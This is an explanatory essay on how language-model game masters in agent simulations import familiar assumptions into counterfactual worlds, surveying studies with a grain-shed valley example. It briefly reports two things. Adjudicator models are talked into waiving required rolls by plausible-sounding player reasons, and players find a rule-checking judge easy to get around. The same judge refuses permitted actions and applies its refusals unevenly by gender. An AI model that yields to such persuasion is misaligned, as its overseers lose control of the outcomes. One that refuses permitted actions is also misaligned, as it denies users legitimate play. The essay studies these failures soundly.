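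Suppose the designer adds a social rule that promises in the valley lapse at sunset. On Monday Ilse promises to help her neighbour with his harvest the next day, and on Tuesday she stays at home. The narrator writes that the neighbour is hurt and that people are talking about her. This is probably a reversion, but it is harder to establish than one involving a smashed jar, because a single falling jar contradicts the rule about unsupported objects, while a single neighbour may just be easily hurt. Only a pattern over many lapsed promises would show that the familiar rule had returned. If the villagers usually resent a lapsed promise, then promises in the valley do bind overnight, despite the designer's rule.

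Program code also gives less protection against familiar social rules. It can halve the grain in a shed or delete Monday's promises from a list at sunset, but it can't easily determine how the neighbour greets Ilse on Tuesday.

### Reactions that the narrator writes

Familiar social rules enter most directly through background characters, whom the game master plays. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) used Concordia to repeat three classic psychology experiments with simulated participants. In one, based on a 1959 study, the participant does a very dull task, turning pegs on a board, and then tells the next participant, Bob, that it was enjoyable. Bob is a background character, and the researchers instructed the game master to make him pleasantly surprised and to have him mention a friend who had found the task boring.

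They could script Bob because the original study documented this exchange, but no such record exists for the valley. If passers-by are unscripted, the narrator generates what they say from its prior. Scripting them all, however, would decide much of the valley's society before the experiment begins.

The designer could instead turn the passers-by into agents, but agents have priors too. In early versions of these simulations, participants distrusted the companies whose products they were rating, turned the pegs as a form of meditation, and objected to eating a worm on grounds of animal and research ethics. Matyas and colleagues attribute this to modern attitudes that were not assumed in the 1950s experiments. They eventually gave participants in the product study a memory of having no ethical concerns and finding the experimenter trustworthy. A plain language model in the same scenes mostly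 failed to show the expected results, so the inserted memories did not produce them alone. But the memories show how much social background a designer may have to override even when the narrator follows a script. Turning the passers-by into agents at least moves their assumptions into the part of the simulation the researcher means to study.

Familiar social rules can also enter when one character tries to persuade another. If Ilse attempts to "convince the miller to share his field", the narrator can report both her speech and his agreement in a single event statement, which makes the miller's decision for him even if he is an agent. The narrator may also decide how a remark affects the listener. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested this in Concordia with short scenes that ended in an indirect request, a veiled threat or an ironic comment. After the listener chose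 an action, one of the game master's components judged whether it affected the other character, and how. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, had difficulty producing coherent effects and often chose actions that did not fit the characters' beliefs. Newer models may do better, but the valley's rules can also change how a character should react to a threat. Ilse's grain shed destroys half of what she puts in it, so she might reasonably thank a man who threatens to burn it down. A narrator that writes "Ilse turned pale" has assumed that the shed is worth protecting.

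Background villagers can also punish unusual behaviour. Let *g* be what Ilse gains by ignoring a lapsed promise, *c* what the villagers' disapproval costs her, and *q* the share of cases in which the narrator has them disapprove. Ignoring the promise pays if

$$
g > qc
$$

If she gains 2 kilograms of grain by working in her own field, but loses 10 when others disapprove and won't lend her tools, keeping her promise is the better choice once *q* exceeds 20%. So if the narrator describes disapproval after one lapsed promise in four, she does better by keeping them all. The researcher would then see agents develop a norm of keeping promises in a world designed without one, even though three-quarters of the individual scenes would look correct.

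The narrator also chooses which events to report. Suppose the villagers share their open fields, and in one season there are 95 quiet exchanges of grain and 5 quarrels. If the narrator describes every quarrel but only a tenth of the quiet exchanges, quarrels will make up about a third of what the villagers hear about, and they may well stop sharing the fields. Comparing the narration with the rules would not reveal this bias, because each report was accurate.

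The designer can influence this choice. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe a game master configured as a "narrative director", with components that cast some agents as protagonists and others as antagonists. This setup encourages conflict. Without it, a model may play conflict down. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) analysed 11,800 stories that GPT-4o-mini wrote about 236 countries. They overwhelmingly shared one plot, in which someone in a small town resolves a minor conflict by returning to tradition and organising community events. These were free-standing stories from one older model, so the result may not carry over to narrated simulations. If it does, a narrator might have the villagers abandon their unfamiliar field-sharing scheme and return to tradition.

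### CosmoAgent and its alien civilisations

CosmoAgent, an early attempt to simulate societies unlike our own, relied mainly on written rules and a checking agent, with no narrator to improvise people's reactions, but familiar assumptions still entered. Xue, Jin and colleagues (2024) built it partly to counter the Earth-centred bias of language models, and describe it in *What if LLMs Have Different World Views*. An agent run by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 governs each civilisation. In every round, the agent chooses a worldview, decides how its resources will grow, and acts towards any civilisations it has discovered.

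Each species has one of three worldviews, and many of the species come from existing science fiction. The pacifists include Vulcans, the militarists include Klingons and the Three-Body civilisation, and the isolationists include Talosians. When a model's Klingons attack someone, the cause could be the worldview in the prompt or the many stories about Klingons in its training text. The record looks the same either way, because the assigned worldview matches how Klingons behave in those stories. Invented names would have helped to separate the two causes.

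The economy has five resources: military capability, technology, production, consumption and storage. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of resource *i*, then in an ordinary round

$$
r_i(t+1) = m_i \, r_i(t), \qquad 1.0 \le m_i \le 2.5, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{5} m_i \le 9
$$

The agent chooses the five multipliers *m<sub>i</sub>*. Some actions change the limits on them. Cooperation, for instance, raises the permitted total to 10 but keeps the military multiplier below 1.6. An agent that divides the ordinary total of 9 equally sets every multiplier to 1.8, and after ten rounds each resource has grown about 357-fold. Since no multiplier can be below 1, a civilisation can't choose to have less of any resource.

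A second language model, the secretary agent, checks that each decision has the right format, stays within the limits, is rational and fits the chosen worldview. The growth multipliers must also agree with sociological theory, and Xue and colleagues give exponential GDP growth as an example. If the secretary rejects three proposals in a row, the civilisation keeps its previous worldview and multipliers. An agent that kept proposing a fourth worldview, or an economy designed to shrink, would therefore be left with its previous settings. This is a severe form of the plausibility check that a Concordia game master may perform, and it blocks the kind of originality that researchers studying alien societies might hope to find.

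The table separates the assumptions that the designers built in from those that the model may have added.

| Familiar assumption | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Economies grow | The designers, through the limits on the multipliers and the secretary's instructions |
| A society is peaceful, warlike or withdrawn | The designers, who allowed only these worldviews |
| Warlike societies destroy weaker ones | The designers, who describe this as a hard-coded doctrine |
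| Withdrawn societies make careful friendly contact | The model, choosing from a menu that the designers wrote |
| Klingons fight and Vulcans don't | The designers, who assigned the worldviews, and possibly the model's knowledge of the fiction |

The built-in assumptions limit what the results can show. Xue and colleagues compared production growth in their civilisations with the history of human GDP, and took the similarity as evidence that the model might also apply to extraterrestrial civilisations. But they had required growth, so some similarity was almost guaranteed. In a simulation of aliens, a close match to human economic history could just as well mean that human assumptions shaped the result.

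The researchers also claim support for Stephen Hawking's warning that broadcasting our location into space could be dangerous. In the simulation, militarist civilisations attacked weaker ones, including Earth. The prompt for militarist civilisations included the line "we must strike first, or we will be eliminated", and the researchers write that these civilisations were programmed to attack with certainty. The simulation can show what follows if a powerful neighbour behaves this way, but it provides no evidence that one would. The researchers planned to measure Earth's survival rate after ten rounds, but they report only descriptions and sample decisions.

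The isolationists' behaviour is more interesting because nobody had programmed it directly. They watched their neighbours, then approached those that seemed safe. The Borg, for example, expressed friendliness towards Earth and called it a calculated risk. However, the prompt did not allow a civilisation that had discovered another to keep silent. It had to choose one of four public actions: expressing friendliness, starting cooperation, rejecting cooperation or launching a war of annihilation. Expressing friendliness carried no direct penalty, so an isolationist that wanted only to stay hidden might have picked it as the least harmful choice.

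An experiment on communication delays gives the clearest sign of the model's own influence. Xue and colleagues compared decisions made with current information about other civilisations with decisions made with delayed information. The delay changed 62% of militarists' public actions with GPT-4 and 37% with GPT-3.5. Both models worked under the same rules, so the difference must come from the models or from chance. Xue and colleagues do not report how often decisions differ between two runs with identical settings, so it is unclear how much of the 62% was random variation.

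Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their political categories may not cover alien behaviour and that language models have an Earth-centred bias. Better models would reduce only part of the problem, because even an agent with no human assumptions would have had to grow its economy and pick one of three human political attitudes.

### A game master that only reacts

A more recent study tried to keep its game master neutral. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, used Concordia to simulate governments in which each agent is an institution, such as a treasury or a parliament. They compared three stylised systems, labelled communist, socialist and US federal, and looked for bribery, fraud, obstruction and other abuses of power. If the game master had introduced corruption into the story, the results would have been worthless, so they took four precautions:

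- The game master only reacts. Its prompt contains no preferred outcome, and it does not introduce corrupt events or alter agents' decisions.
- A consent check stops one agent from forcing another to act.
- Charters, which forbid bribes and collusion in the runs that use them, go into the agents' memories and stay out of the game master's prompt.
- A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the transcripts and decides whether corruption occurred.

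The researchers also had people assess 200 transcript segments. The human majority agreed with 82% of the judge's reports of corruption, and the judge found 74% of the segments that the majority considered corrupt.

The table shows the percentage of runs in which the judge counted at least one segment as a governance failure, the study's broadest measure.

| Model playing the institutions | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
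|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail nearly everywhere. Each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs. For GPT-5-mini, the 95% confidence intervals are 47% to 99.7% under the communist system and 7% to 65% under the socialist one, so even this large difference is uncertain.

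The precautions do block some of the ways familiar social rules could enter. The consent check stops the game master from writing that the president orders the central bank to print money and the bank obeys, because the bank has to decide for itself. The game master's instructions do not mention corruption, so they give it no reason to look for a scandal. The separate judge prevents a model from marking its own behaviour leniently.

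But the game master still decides what happens, including whether auditors investigating the treasury find a hidden payment. An instruction to be neutral doesn't settle this, so the answer comes from the model's prior about audits, and perhaps about audits in that kind of state. The training text contains a great deal about corruption under communism, which could affect both the agents and the narrator. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru removed the labels "communist", "socialist" and "US federal" in additional runs with GPT-5-mini and saw broadly the same pattern, so the labels alone are an unlikely cause. However, the communist system includes a Politburo and a planning authority called Gosplan, and unless those names were also changed, they would still identify the system as Soviet.

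The consent check protects agents but not background characters, who have no one to consent for them. One of the judge's examples of corruption describes fuel smugglers bribing junior transport officers. Neither group is on the list of agents, so if they appeared in a transcript, an agent or the game master must have invented them. The judge evaluates the passage regardless of who wrote it, and a single qualifying segment makes the whole run count as a failure.

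The game master's choice of who acts next may also matter. The study's default settings leave this choice to the game master and limit a run to 40 steps. If one institution acts at each step, the 28 institutions in the federal system get an average of 1.4 turns each, and the 21 in the communist system get 1.9. If the game master never calls on an institution, a consent check can't help it, and an audit office in that position can't expose anyone.

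Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru acknowledge that the way the game master routes interactions and resolves disputes may partly explain their finding. They wrote a version for a different framework but report no results from it. They also planned runs without the game master's intermediate reasoning steps but had not carried them out.

Their precaution of keeping the charter from the game master would do harm in a counterfactual world. It makes sense when the charter forbids bribery, because the model has already learned what bribery is and what usually follows from it. But if only the villagers are told that promises lapse at sunset, the narrator's context doesn't contain that rule, and background characters will resent lapsed promises as people normally would. In the valley, the narrator's context has to include the social rules, but it should leave out which institutions the researcher hopes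 to see.

### One economy in two kinds of simulation

A comparison with a simulation that has no narrator might reveal the narrator's influence. Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, built roughly the same economy twice. One version extended an existing simulation, the AI-Economist, and used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The other version used Concordia.

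In both versions, six agents use wood, stone and iron to build houses. Three are skilled builders and three are novices, who can buy houses or building skill from the others. All six agents live under one of three governments. The first, which Dizaji calls Full-Libertarian, lets each agent decide which resource its taxes will support. In the second, Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian, the agents vote and the government follows the result. In the third, Full-Utilitarian, the government decides.

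| | Reinforcement learning | Concordia |
|---|---|---|
| How agents choose | They learn what increases their reward | A language model considers their situation and what a person like them would do |
| What decides outcomes | Program code | The game master |
| Who sets taxes | A trained planner, rewarded for social welfare | The game master, told to favour either equality or productivity |
| What Dizaji compared | Houses built relative to houses or skill traded | Amounts of building and trading |
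| Which government came out highest | The one with voting | Full-Utilitarian when the aim was equality, Full-Libertarian when it was productivity |

The narrator could be the reason the results differed. The Concordia game master also served as the government. It set taxes, counted votes in the second system and chose the investments itself in the third. The same model therefore decided both what the government did and how well it worked. The Concordia results also match a political stereotype that collective government is good for equality and individual freedom is good for productivity. A model that had learned this stereotype could have produced the pattern without working through the economy's rules.

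The agents' own behavior could explain the result equally well. Reinforcement learners repeat actions that earn reward, while Concordia agents do what seems appropriate for people in their position. If they believed they lived in a society devoted to productivity, they might have built and traded more for that reason, even if the narrator decided outcomes neutrally.

There are also simpler explanations. Dizaji ran each Concordia setting only once and described the Full-Utilitarian government's advantage in the equality condition as slight, so another run might have given a different order. The two versions used different measures. A government whose agents build the most can still have a low ratio of building to trading if those agents trade even more. The planner and the game master also had slightly different goals.

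Dizaji presents the project as exploratory and says the findings need further evaluation. Too much changed between the two versions to attribute the difference to either the agents or the narrator. A more informative comparison would keep the Concordia agents and let the AI-Economist's code set the taxes and settle the trades. If the voting system then scored highest on the same measure over many runs, the narrator would be the more likely cause of the original difference.

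## How agents' assumptions become facts and errors build up

Agents can also bring familiar assumptions into the simulated world through how they word their attempts. Suppose Ilse's attempt is "I lock up the grain to keep it safe". Locking up the grain is up to her, but "to keep it safe" is a prediction, and under the valley's rules it is false. The game master should accept the action and work out the result separately, but it may write "Ilse locked up the grain, keeping it safe", which makes her prediction part of the event statement.

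The attempt may well be the most recent and specific text about the shed in the narrator's context, so its wording may outweigh the general halving rule. Once the narrator writes in the event statement that the grain is safe, nothing prompts the component that tracks grain to record a loss.

Some premises are harder to spot. If Ilse hurries to "get the harvest in before the thieves come" and the narrator lets her finish in time, the valley now has thieves. If the narrator lets her "take back the sack my neighbour owes me", the neighbour's debt also becomes a fact, and perhaps so does a custom of lending.

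The narrator may also omit that a premise was only someone's opinion. In one of the Concordia scenes that Lombardi and Lenci examined, the game master's notes included a character's belief about his sister. The game master left this belief out when it condensed its notes into an event statement, and the effects it generated next did not fit the scene. In the valley, "Ilse believes the grain will be safe" could similarly become "the grain is safe".

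### How often adjudicators accept a player's reasoning

Tabletop games can be used to measure this, because their rulebooks limit what a player can make happen just by describing it. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on a horror game in which risky actions require a dice roll. Each model read a description of the true situation and a player's statement, then decided whether the player had to roll. Experienced human game masters had checked the correct answers. The researchers worded each statement in four ways without changing the situation.

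When the player simply stated the action, the models made the wrong decision 3.63% of the time on average. When the statement included a plausible but irrelevant reason why the action would work, they were wrong 17.05% of the time. The other two wordings fell in between. Nearly all the errors favoured the player. The models waived 9.26% of the required rolls but asked for a needless roll in only 0.08% of routine cases.

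Error rates varied widely between models. With the added reason, GPT-5.4 was wrong 43.14% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 3.04%. Newer models were not reliably better than older ones from the same company, and the two models that Chen and colleagues classed as reasoning models had no advantage. Error rates were only slightly higher in ancient China than in a modern city, but the same physics applied in both settings, so this doesn't show how the models would handle the valley.

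"To keep it safe" is a mild example of an attempt that includes its own reason for success. However, the 17.05% figure doesn't estimate how often a narrator would accept it, because the test statements were meant to win the player an exemption, while Ilse is merely mistaken. The models also made one isolated decision about a dice roll, without narrating a result. The researchers left out persuasion and other social skills because human game masters judge them differently, so the study doesn't cover promises or threats.

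### A judge that checks each action first

A designer could have a separate model check each attempt before the narrator sees it. In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) built an automated game master with such a judge for a simplified *Dungeons & Dragons*. They tested four older or smaller models as the judge, using players' requests for forbidden actions. The requests covered eleven kinds of pressure, with ten prompts for each kind and twenty repetitions of every prompt.

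The judge usually refused. Gemma 2, the smallest model whose size the researchers report, gave in least often, and the much larger Llama 3.3 gave in most often. But of nine experienced players who tried the whole system, six found the checks easy or fairly easy to get around, although six also considered the judge's refusals mostly legitimate.

The judge also refused actions that it should have allowed. It stopped a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost because ghosts are not physical beings, and it advised against a female character exploring a dungeon alone after accepting the same action from a male one. In the valley, a judge like this might correctly reject Ilse's claim that the shed is safe and then forbid her to store a jar on the ceiling. The judge would be a second place where a model's prior could enter the simulation.

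### When one model plays both agent and narrator

A check on an assumption works best when the checker doesn't share it. Matyas and colleagues describe Concordia's actors as working by "predictive pattern completion", and the narrator completes patterns too. If the same model plays both, Ilse will probably expect a shed to protect grain in many of the same situations as the narrator does. When she reads that her harvest is dry, as she predicted, nothing prompts her to question the report.

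The overlap matters because Ilse can notice the narrator's errors only when she doesn't share them. Suppose she wrongly expects the familiar outcome in 30% of scenes and the narrator wrongly produces it in 30%. If these errors are independent, they coincide in 9% of scenes, which leaves 21% in which only the narrator is wrong and Ilse has some chance of noticing. If the errors always fall in the same scenes, she notices none of them.

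Using a model from another company as the narrator may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. This agreement was stronger between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to accept wrong answers it would have given itself.

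*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

Chen and colleagues found no such effect of shared origin. After adjusting for how persuasive each set of statements was and how resistant each model family was, they found that models made between 0.88 and 1.11 times the expected number of errors on statements written by a model from their own family. This suggests that a narrator is not especially easily persuaded by models from its own family. But those statements were arguments for something the situation contradicted, whereas the concern in the valley is that agent and narrator share an expectation from the start. The multiple-choice results are closer to that case, although they come from factual questions rather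 than narration.

A shared model can still identify faults in its own output when asked. When Lombardi and Lenci had GPT-4o-mini rate the coherence of the effects it had generated in Concordia, its highest average score was 2.11 out of 5, and its ratings were fairly close to those of human annotators. They had it compare each effect with the original scene instead of the event statement, which matters because "the grain is dry" agrees with an event statement in which the grain is already safe.

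Smooth interaction is weak evidence that a simulation is working. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) found in *Is this the real life?* that models did better at simulated social tasks when one model wrote every character with full knowledge of the scene than when separate agents each knew only their own part. The premises a game master accepts can also affect the final scores. In the Concordia Contest, a language model scored agents on the outcomes that the game master had generated (*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, 2025). An agent could therefore have earned points for optimistic wording that the game master accepted.

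### How accepted details harden

A false detail is easiest to correct before anyone has acted on it. If "the grain is safe" is recorded only in one of the game master's components, the narrator can still correct it by describing a half-empty shed. Once Ilse has seen dry grain, told her neighbour and helped him build a shed, a correction would contradict what several villagers remember.

The way a system stores events can bring the detail back repeatedly. *CriticaLLM* attaches notes about past events to squares on its map and returns them to the prompt whenever a player comes near, so a broken door stays broken. In the valley, the same method would return a note that the grain was safe to the narrator's prompt each time someone walked past the shed.

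*Better Fiction via Retcon Planning* (Gwern, 2026) addresses the opposite problem in text adventures. The program commits too early to a hidden plot, the player strays from it, and the model has to contradict itself, let the story drift or force the player back. Gwern proposes that the program periodically discard the hidden world and invent a new one that explains everything the player has seen. Fans call such a revision a retcon, short for retroactive continuity. The story then continues from a short summary of the new world. Gwern knew of no one who had tried this with language models, and the essay reports no test.

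The essay also describes the danger of "rubber reality". For example, a mystery can't keep changing the culprit after the player has examined the clues. Gwern therefore suggests a "commitment budget", under which observed events stay fixed, hidden facts become harder to change once they have had visible consequences, and unused hidden facts remain easy to change.

This is sensible for fiction, but in the valley it would preserve the narrator's mistakes. Suppose the narrator reports by mistake that Ilse's grain survived the night. The budget keeps the report because it is now an observed event, and the program looks for a world that fits it, perhaps one where slate roofs are harmless or the halving happens only in wet weather. The mistake would then become a new law of nature, and villagers who built slate-roofed granaries would be responding to it correctly.

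A narrator may invent an exception to a rule without any planned rewriting, because it has to continue from a memory that conflicts with the rule and the exception reconciles the two. In an experiment, the stated rules must therefore take priority over observed events. If they conflict, the researcher should record an error rather than let the narrator explain the conflict away.

### What slips do to the grain

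The effect of repeated slips can be worked out with a simple model, which is an illustration made for the valley and not a published result. Let *q* be the slip rate. When the narrator slips about stored grain, it lets the grain keep instead of halving it. When it slips about grain on open ground, it has pests eat half instead of letting the grain grow by a tenth. For this calculation, suppose the designer has also written that nothing eats the grain, so that the pests break a stated rule. The expected amount is multiplied each night by

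$$
\text{stored: } 0.5(1-q) + q = 0.5 + 0.5q
$$

$$
\text{open: } 1.1(1-q) + 0.5q = 1.1 - 0.6q
$$

The table starts from 100 measures of grain and gives the expected amounts after three nights.

| Slip rate *q* | Stored grain | Open grain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 133.1 |
| 0.05 | 14.5 | 122.5 |
| 0.2 | 21.6 | 94.1 |
| 0.25 | 24.4 | 85.7 |
| 0.6 | 51.2 | 40.5 |

Open grain stops growing when 1.1 − 0.6*q* equals 1, which happens at *q* = 1/6, or about 17%. Above that rate, food in the valley is no longer plentiful, and the villagers have a reason to ration, guard or steal it, even though the designer gave them none. Storing becomes the better choice only when *q* exceeds 6/11, or about 55%. At a slip rate of 20%, then, the villagers live with scarcity, although the field still leaves them more than four times as much grain as the shed.

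The model assumes that the narrator slips equally often about sheds and fields, that every slip has the same effect, and that each night is independent of the others. The first assumption matters most. If the narrator slips only about sheds, grain in the field still grows by a tenth while stored grain at best stays the same, so the field remains the better choice even at a slip rate of 100%. An accepted premise that sheds are safe can make storing grain look harmless, but storage becomes worthwhile only if the narrator also damages the grain in the field.

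Individual villagers' results also differ from the averages. At a slip rate of 20%, about half the harvests left outside for three nights have no slips and reach 133.1 measures. The rest end at 60.5 or less, so two villagers could honestly disagree about whether fields are safe. If slips cluster, so that one harvest in five has a slip every night and the others have none, the expected amounts change to 30 for stored grain and 109 for open grain.

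### When the narrator learns from its own mistakes

Errors are likely to cluster, because the narrator reads its own earlier outcomes. Models become less accurate as a sequence of events gets longer, and errors in the record can make this worse. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and edited the record so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models coped well with a long, correct record but still did worse when it contained errors.

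Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers. But a narrator has to refer back to its history to stay consistent about who owns the shed and what happened yesterday.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also gives reason for caution about relying on reasoning to correct errors. In tests of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks, failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10% to 20%. The new errors resembled the old ones in structure, and the effect persisted even when the models had feedback or had correctly checked the earlier attempts.

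A second simple model adds this influence to the valley. Let *q*<sub>0</sub> be the slip rate when the record contains no familiar outcomes, *f* the share of past events that the narrator has told the familiar way, and *b* the strength of their influence. Then

$$
q = q_0 + bf
$$

In the long run the share of familiar events settles at the rate at which the narrator produces them, so *f* equals *q*. Substituting and solving gives

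$$
q = \frac{q_0}{1-b}
$$

With *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.05 and *b* = 0.8, the narrator's slip rate rises from 5% of outcomes to 25% in the long run, which is enough to turn growing fields into shrinking ones.

The rise is slow, however. Starting from an empty record, the expected slip rate is about 18% after 100 events and 21% after 1,000. The first few outcomes have a lasting effect. If the first event is a reversion, the expected rate after 100 events is about 51%, compared with 16% if it is not. Two runs with identical settings could therefore have such different slip rates that their villages seem to follow different laws.

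This model assumes that the influence is linear, that every past event counts equally, and that *b* stays constant and below 1, with *q*<sub>0</sub> + *b* no greater than 1. Concordia's memory search probably violates the second assumption, since it is more likely to retrieve a report about Ilse's shed when she next uses it. The agents also add to *b*, because villagers who have heard that sheds work will include that premise in more of their attempts, giving the narrator more chances to accept it.

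The value of 0.8 is only an example, and researchers have to measure *b* for each combination of narrator, memory and agents. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues suggests a way to measure the narrator's contribution. A researcher could prepare records with different shares of familiar outcomes, ask the narrator to continue each one, and see how steeply the slip rate rises with that share. If it hardly rises, *b* is close to zero and the long-run slip rate stays near *q*<sub>0</sub>.

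## Keeping the world's rules outside the narrator

A narrator can let Ilse's stored grain survive the night only if it determines how much grain is left. If program code calculates the amount, the narrator's prior can't affect it. A designer can move a little or a lot of the narrator's work into code, and the table orders the main designs by how much they leave to a language model.

| Design | What the language model receives | What it can still change | How the design fails |
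|---|---|---|---|
| Free narration | A description of the world and the attempted action | Every outcome | The rule never reaches the context, or the model ignores it |
| Rules repeated in the prompt | The same, with the rules word for word in every call | Every outcome | The model ignores a rule or applies it too widely |
| Narration checked by a second model | The rules and the narrator's draft | Any outcome that the checker accepts | The checker misses familiar errors, or rejects outcomes that are strange but correct |
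| Structured state with narrated description | Facts that code has already updated | The wording, and any detail outside the record | The prose contradicts the record or adds a false cause, such as a thief |
| Fully computed world | Nothing, because no model helps to decide outcomes | No outcome | The code doesn't cover an action that the designer did not foresee |

### When a language model decides the outcome

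Free narration takes the least work and can handle anything a villager tries. Repeating the rules in every prompt adds little work and prevents reversion caused by a missing rule. A game master that only reacts to the agents, like the one in the corruption study, starts fewer events of its own. But in all these designs, the model still determines how each attempt turns out.

A checking model tends to miss errors that it would make itself, and it may reject correct outcomes because they look wrong. In the valley, such rejections can cause reversions. Each time the checker rejects a correct account of a jar on the ceiling, the narrator has to rewrite it and may write that the jar smashed, and the checker may accept that version.

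Checking a move is easier when there is a record to compare it with. *Simulation Streams* (Sunehag and Leibo, 2025) had three characters play catch in a park while the simulation kept track of the ball. A character who tried to throw a ball she didn't have got one chance to revise her move. Gemini 2.0 Flash made no such mistakes in 250 decisions per character, while the older Gemini 1.5 Flash made considerably more. But the real world has the same rule, so this doesn't show how well the models would follow an unfamiliar one.

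Keeping a record also doesn't help if a language model chooses the values in it. In *An Initial Design for Generative Game Mechanics via LLM Function Emulation*, Spendlove and Kline built a dungeon game where ordinary code moves the player's knight and Llama 3.3 settles the fights. The model reads descriptions of the two fighters and rates the damage to each with a word from "none" to "fatal". The program converts each word into a share of that fighter's health.

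In Spendlove and Kline's tests, the player always did some damage and never took more than medium damage, even against a strong enemy. The prompts contained no instruction to do this, and they suggest that the model was favouring the player. Replacing a small knife with a large dragon-slaying sword didn't have the expected effect. Yet the game's records contain exact health values, which look like computed outcomes.

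### Fixing the scenes in advance

A designer can also keep the narrator but give it less to invent. Matyas and colleagues divided each of their psychology experiments into scenes, each of which fixed the location, background characters and events for one stage. They wrote many of the events into the participants' memories, so the game master could not change them. In the peg-turning study, for instance, participants received a memory of having agreed to tell Bob that the task was enjoyable.

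The scenes alone did not make the simulations run as intended. Gemma 2, the model behind both the participants and the game master, kept supplying motives that the original experiments had not involved. The researchers dealt with these one at a time:

- Starting everyone in a café unsettled some participants, and starting them in a library led them to think like academic researchers. The researchers eventually let each participant begin somewhere that suited their character.
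- Participants often preferred products that the researchers had chosen as undesirable, because they distrusted consumer technology. The researchers had the experimenter define desirability as "net usefulness".
- Keeping the dull task dull took three changes at once. The experimenter said that it didn't test skill or focus, the simulation asked only what simple action the participant would take with the pegboard, and an inserted memory described the task as tedious.
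- Participants helped the stressed experimenter whatever the pay. The researchers had to write into memory several times that $5 was very little money or that $200 was generous.
- Participants who had to wait alone with the worm became annoyed at the poor organisation, until the researchers presented the wait as part of the experiment.

After these changes, between 60% and 86% of the participants with theory-based reasoning ate the worm when the experimenter assigned it to them and then offered an alternative. In the original study, 80% did.

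Matyas and colleagues consider this tuning part of the method, because each fix reveals a condition that the original theory left unstated. They were trying to reproduce published results, so they knew when to stop, but no such results exist for the valley. If a researcher keeps editing the villagers' memories until they abandon their granaries, her edits have produced the finding. Scenes can safely fix when night falls and who is present, but they should not give the villagers opinions about sheds.

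### Recording the state apart from the prose

If the facts of a world exist only in prose, a narrator can change them by writing a different sentence. Huang, Li and Fang (2026), in *Orchestrated Reality*, therefore keep the state of a game world in structured files, which record such things as where each character is and what a town's laws are. On each turn, the program collects the part of the state that matters to the player's action. A language model then writes the next piece of story and, alongside it, a list of proposed changes to the files. The program checks each change *δ*:

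$$
\text{Valid}(\delta) = \text{SchemaOK}(\delta) \land \text{PermOK}(\delta) \land \text{RuleOK}(\delta)
$$

Each change the model proposes must have the right format, come from someone with permission to make it, and obey the game's rules. The program saves the valid changes together and logs them. For example, when a player walks into a tavern, the model describes the smell of ale and proposes a new position for the player. Players may change their own position, and the rules allow anyone to enter a public tavern, so the program saves the change.

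These checks can stop improper changes but don't detect when the model omits a required one. When Ilse locks her shed, the model might propose only that the door is now locked. That change is valid, but the grain hasn't been halved overnight, so she still has 40 kilograms at dawn. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the nightly halving a scheduled event, which the framework can run on its own clock.

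Nothing checks the story text either. Huang and colleagues report that a character's missing finger moved between the left and right hand during a 24-turn session, a detail not recorded in their files. They describe the framework as work in progress. They report no measured benefit because their trial comparisons were too small and the scores varied too much.

PAYADOR, an interactive storytelling system from 2024, gives the language model less freedom. Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues tested an extended version with eight players in *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*. A player can type anything. The model reads the text alongside the recorded state and chooses from a list of transformations, which are changes the programmers wrote in advance. The three transformations in the extended version move an item, open a blocked location, or move the player's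 character. Code then checks the chosen changes and carries them out.

The transformations describe results without specifying the method. In one scenario, a girl has to fetch her turtle from a locked garden. Some players used the key and others broke the lock with a hammer. One went in through a window that the description mentioned but the designers had not intended as an entrance. The program needed no special code for windows, because the character still reached the garden. A similar list for the valley might contain "grain moves under a roof" and "grain moves into the open", which would apply whether a villager used a cart, a bucket or her apron.

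### Choosing what the model may write

Simulation Streams, the framework from Google DeepMind that ran the game of catch, lets the designer decide for each variable whether code or a language model sets it. A program consists of operators that run in sequence. Each one assigns a value to a variable and adds the assignment to a growing text as a new line. An operator contains:

- a formula for calculating the value;
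- a condition that determines when a language model writes the value instead;
- a query that selects which earlier lines the model sees;
- the name of the operator that runs next.

In the introductory example, an agent looks for cheese in a grid of 25 squares. The designer writes the whole first step, which also shows the model what format to follow. From the second step on, code and the model share the work:

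| Line in the text | What sets it |
|---|---|
| The plan and the next movement | The language model |
| The new location | Code, which adds the movement and keeps the agent on the grid |
| The squares searched so far | Code |
| Whether the agent has found the cheese | Code, which looks up the location on a stored map |
| The summary of the step | The language model |

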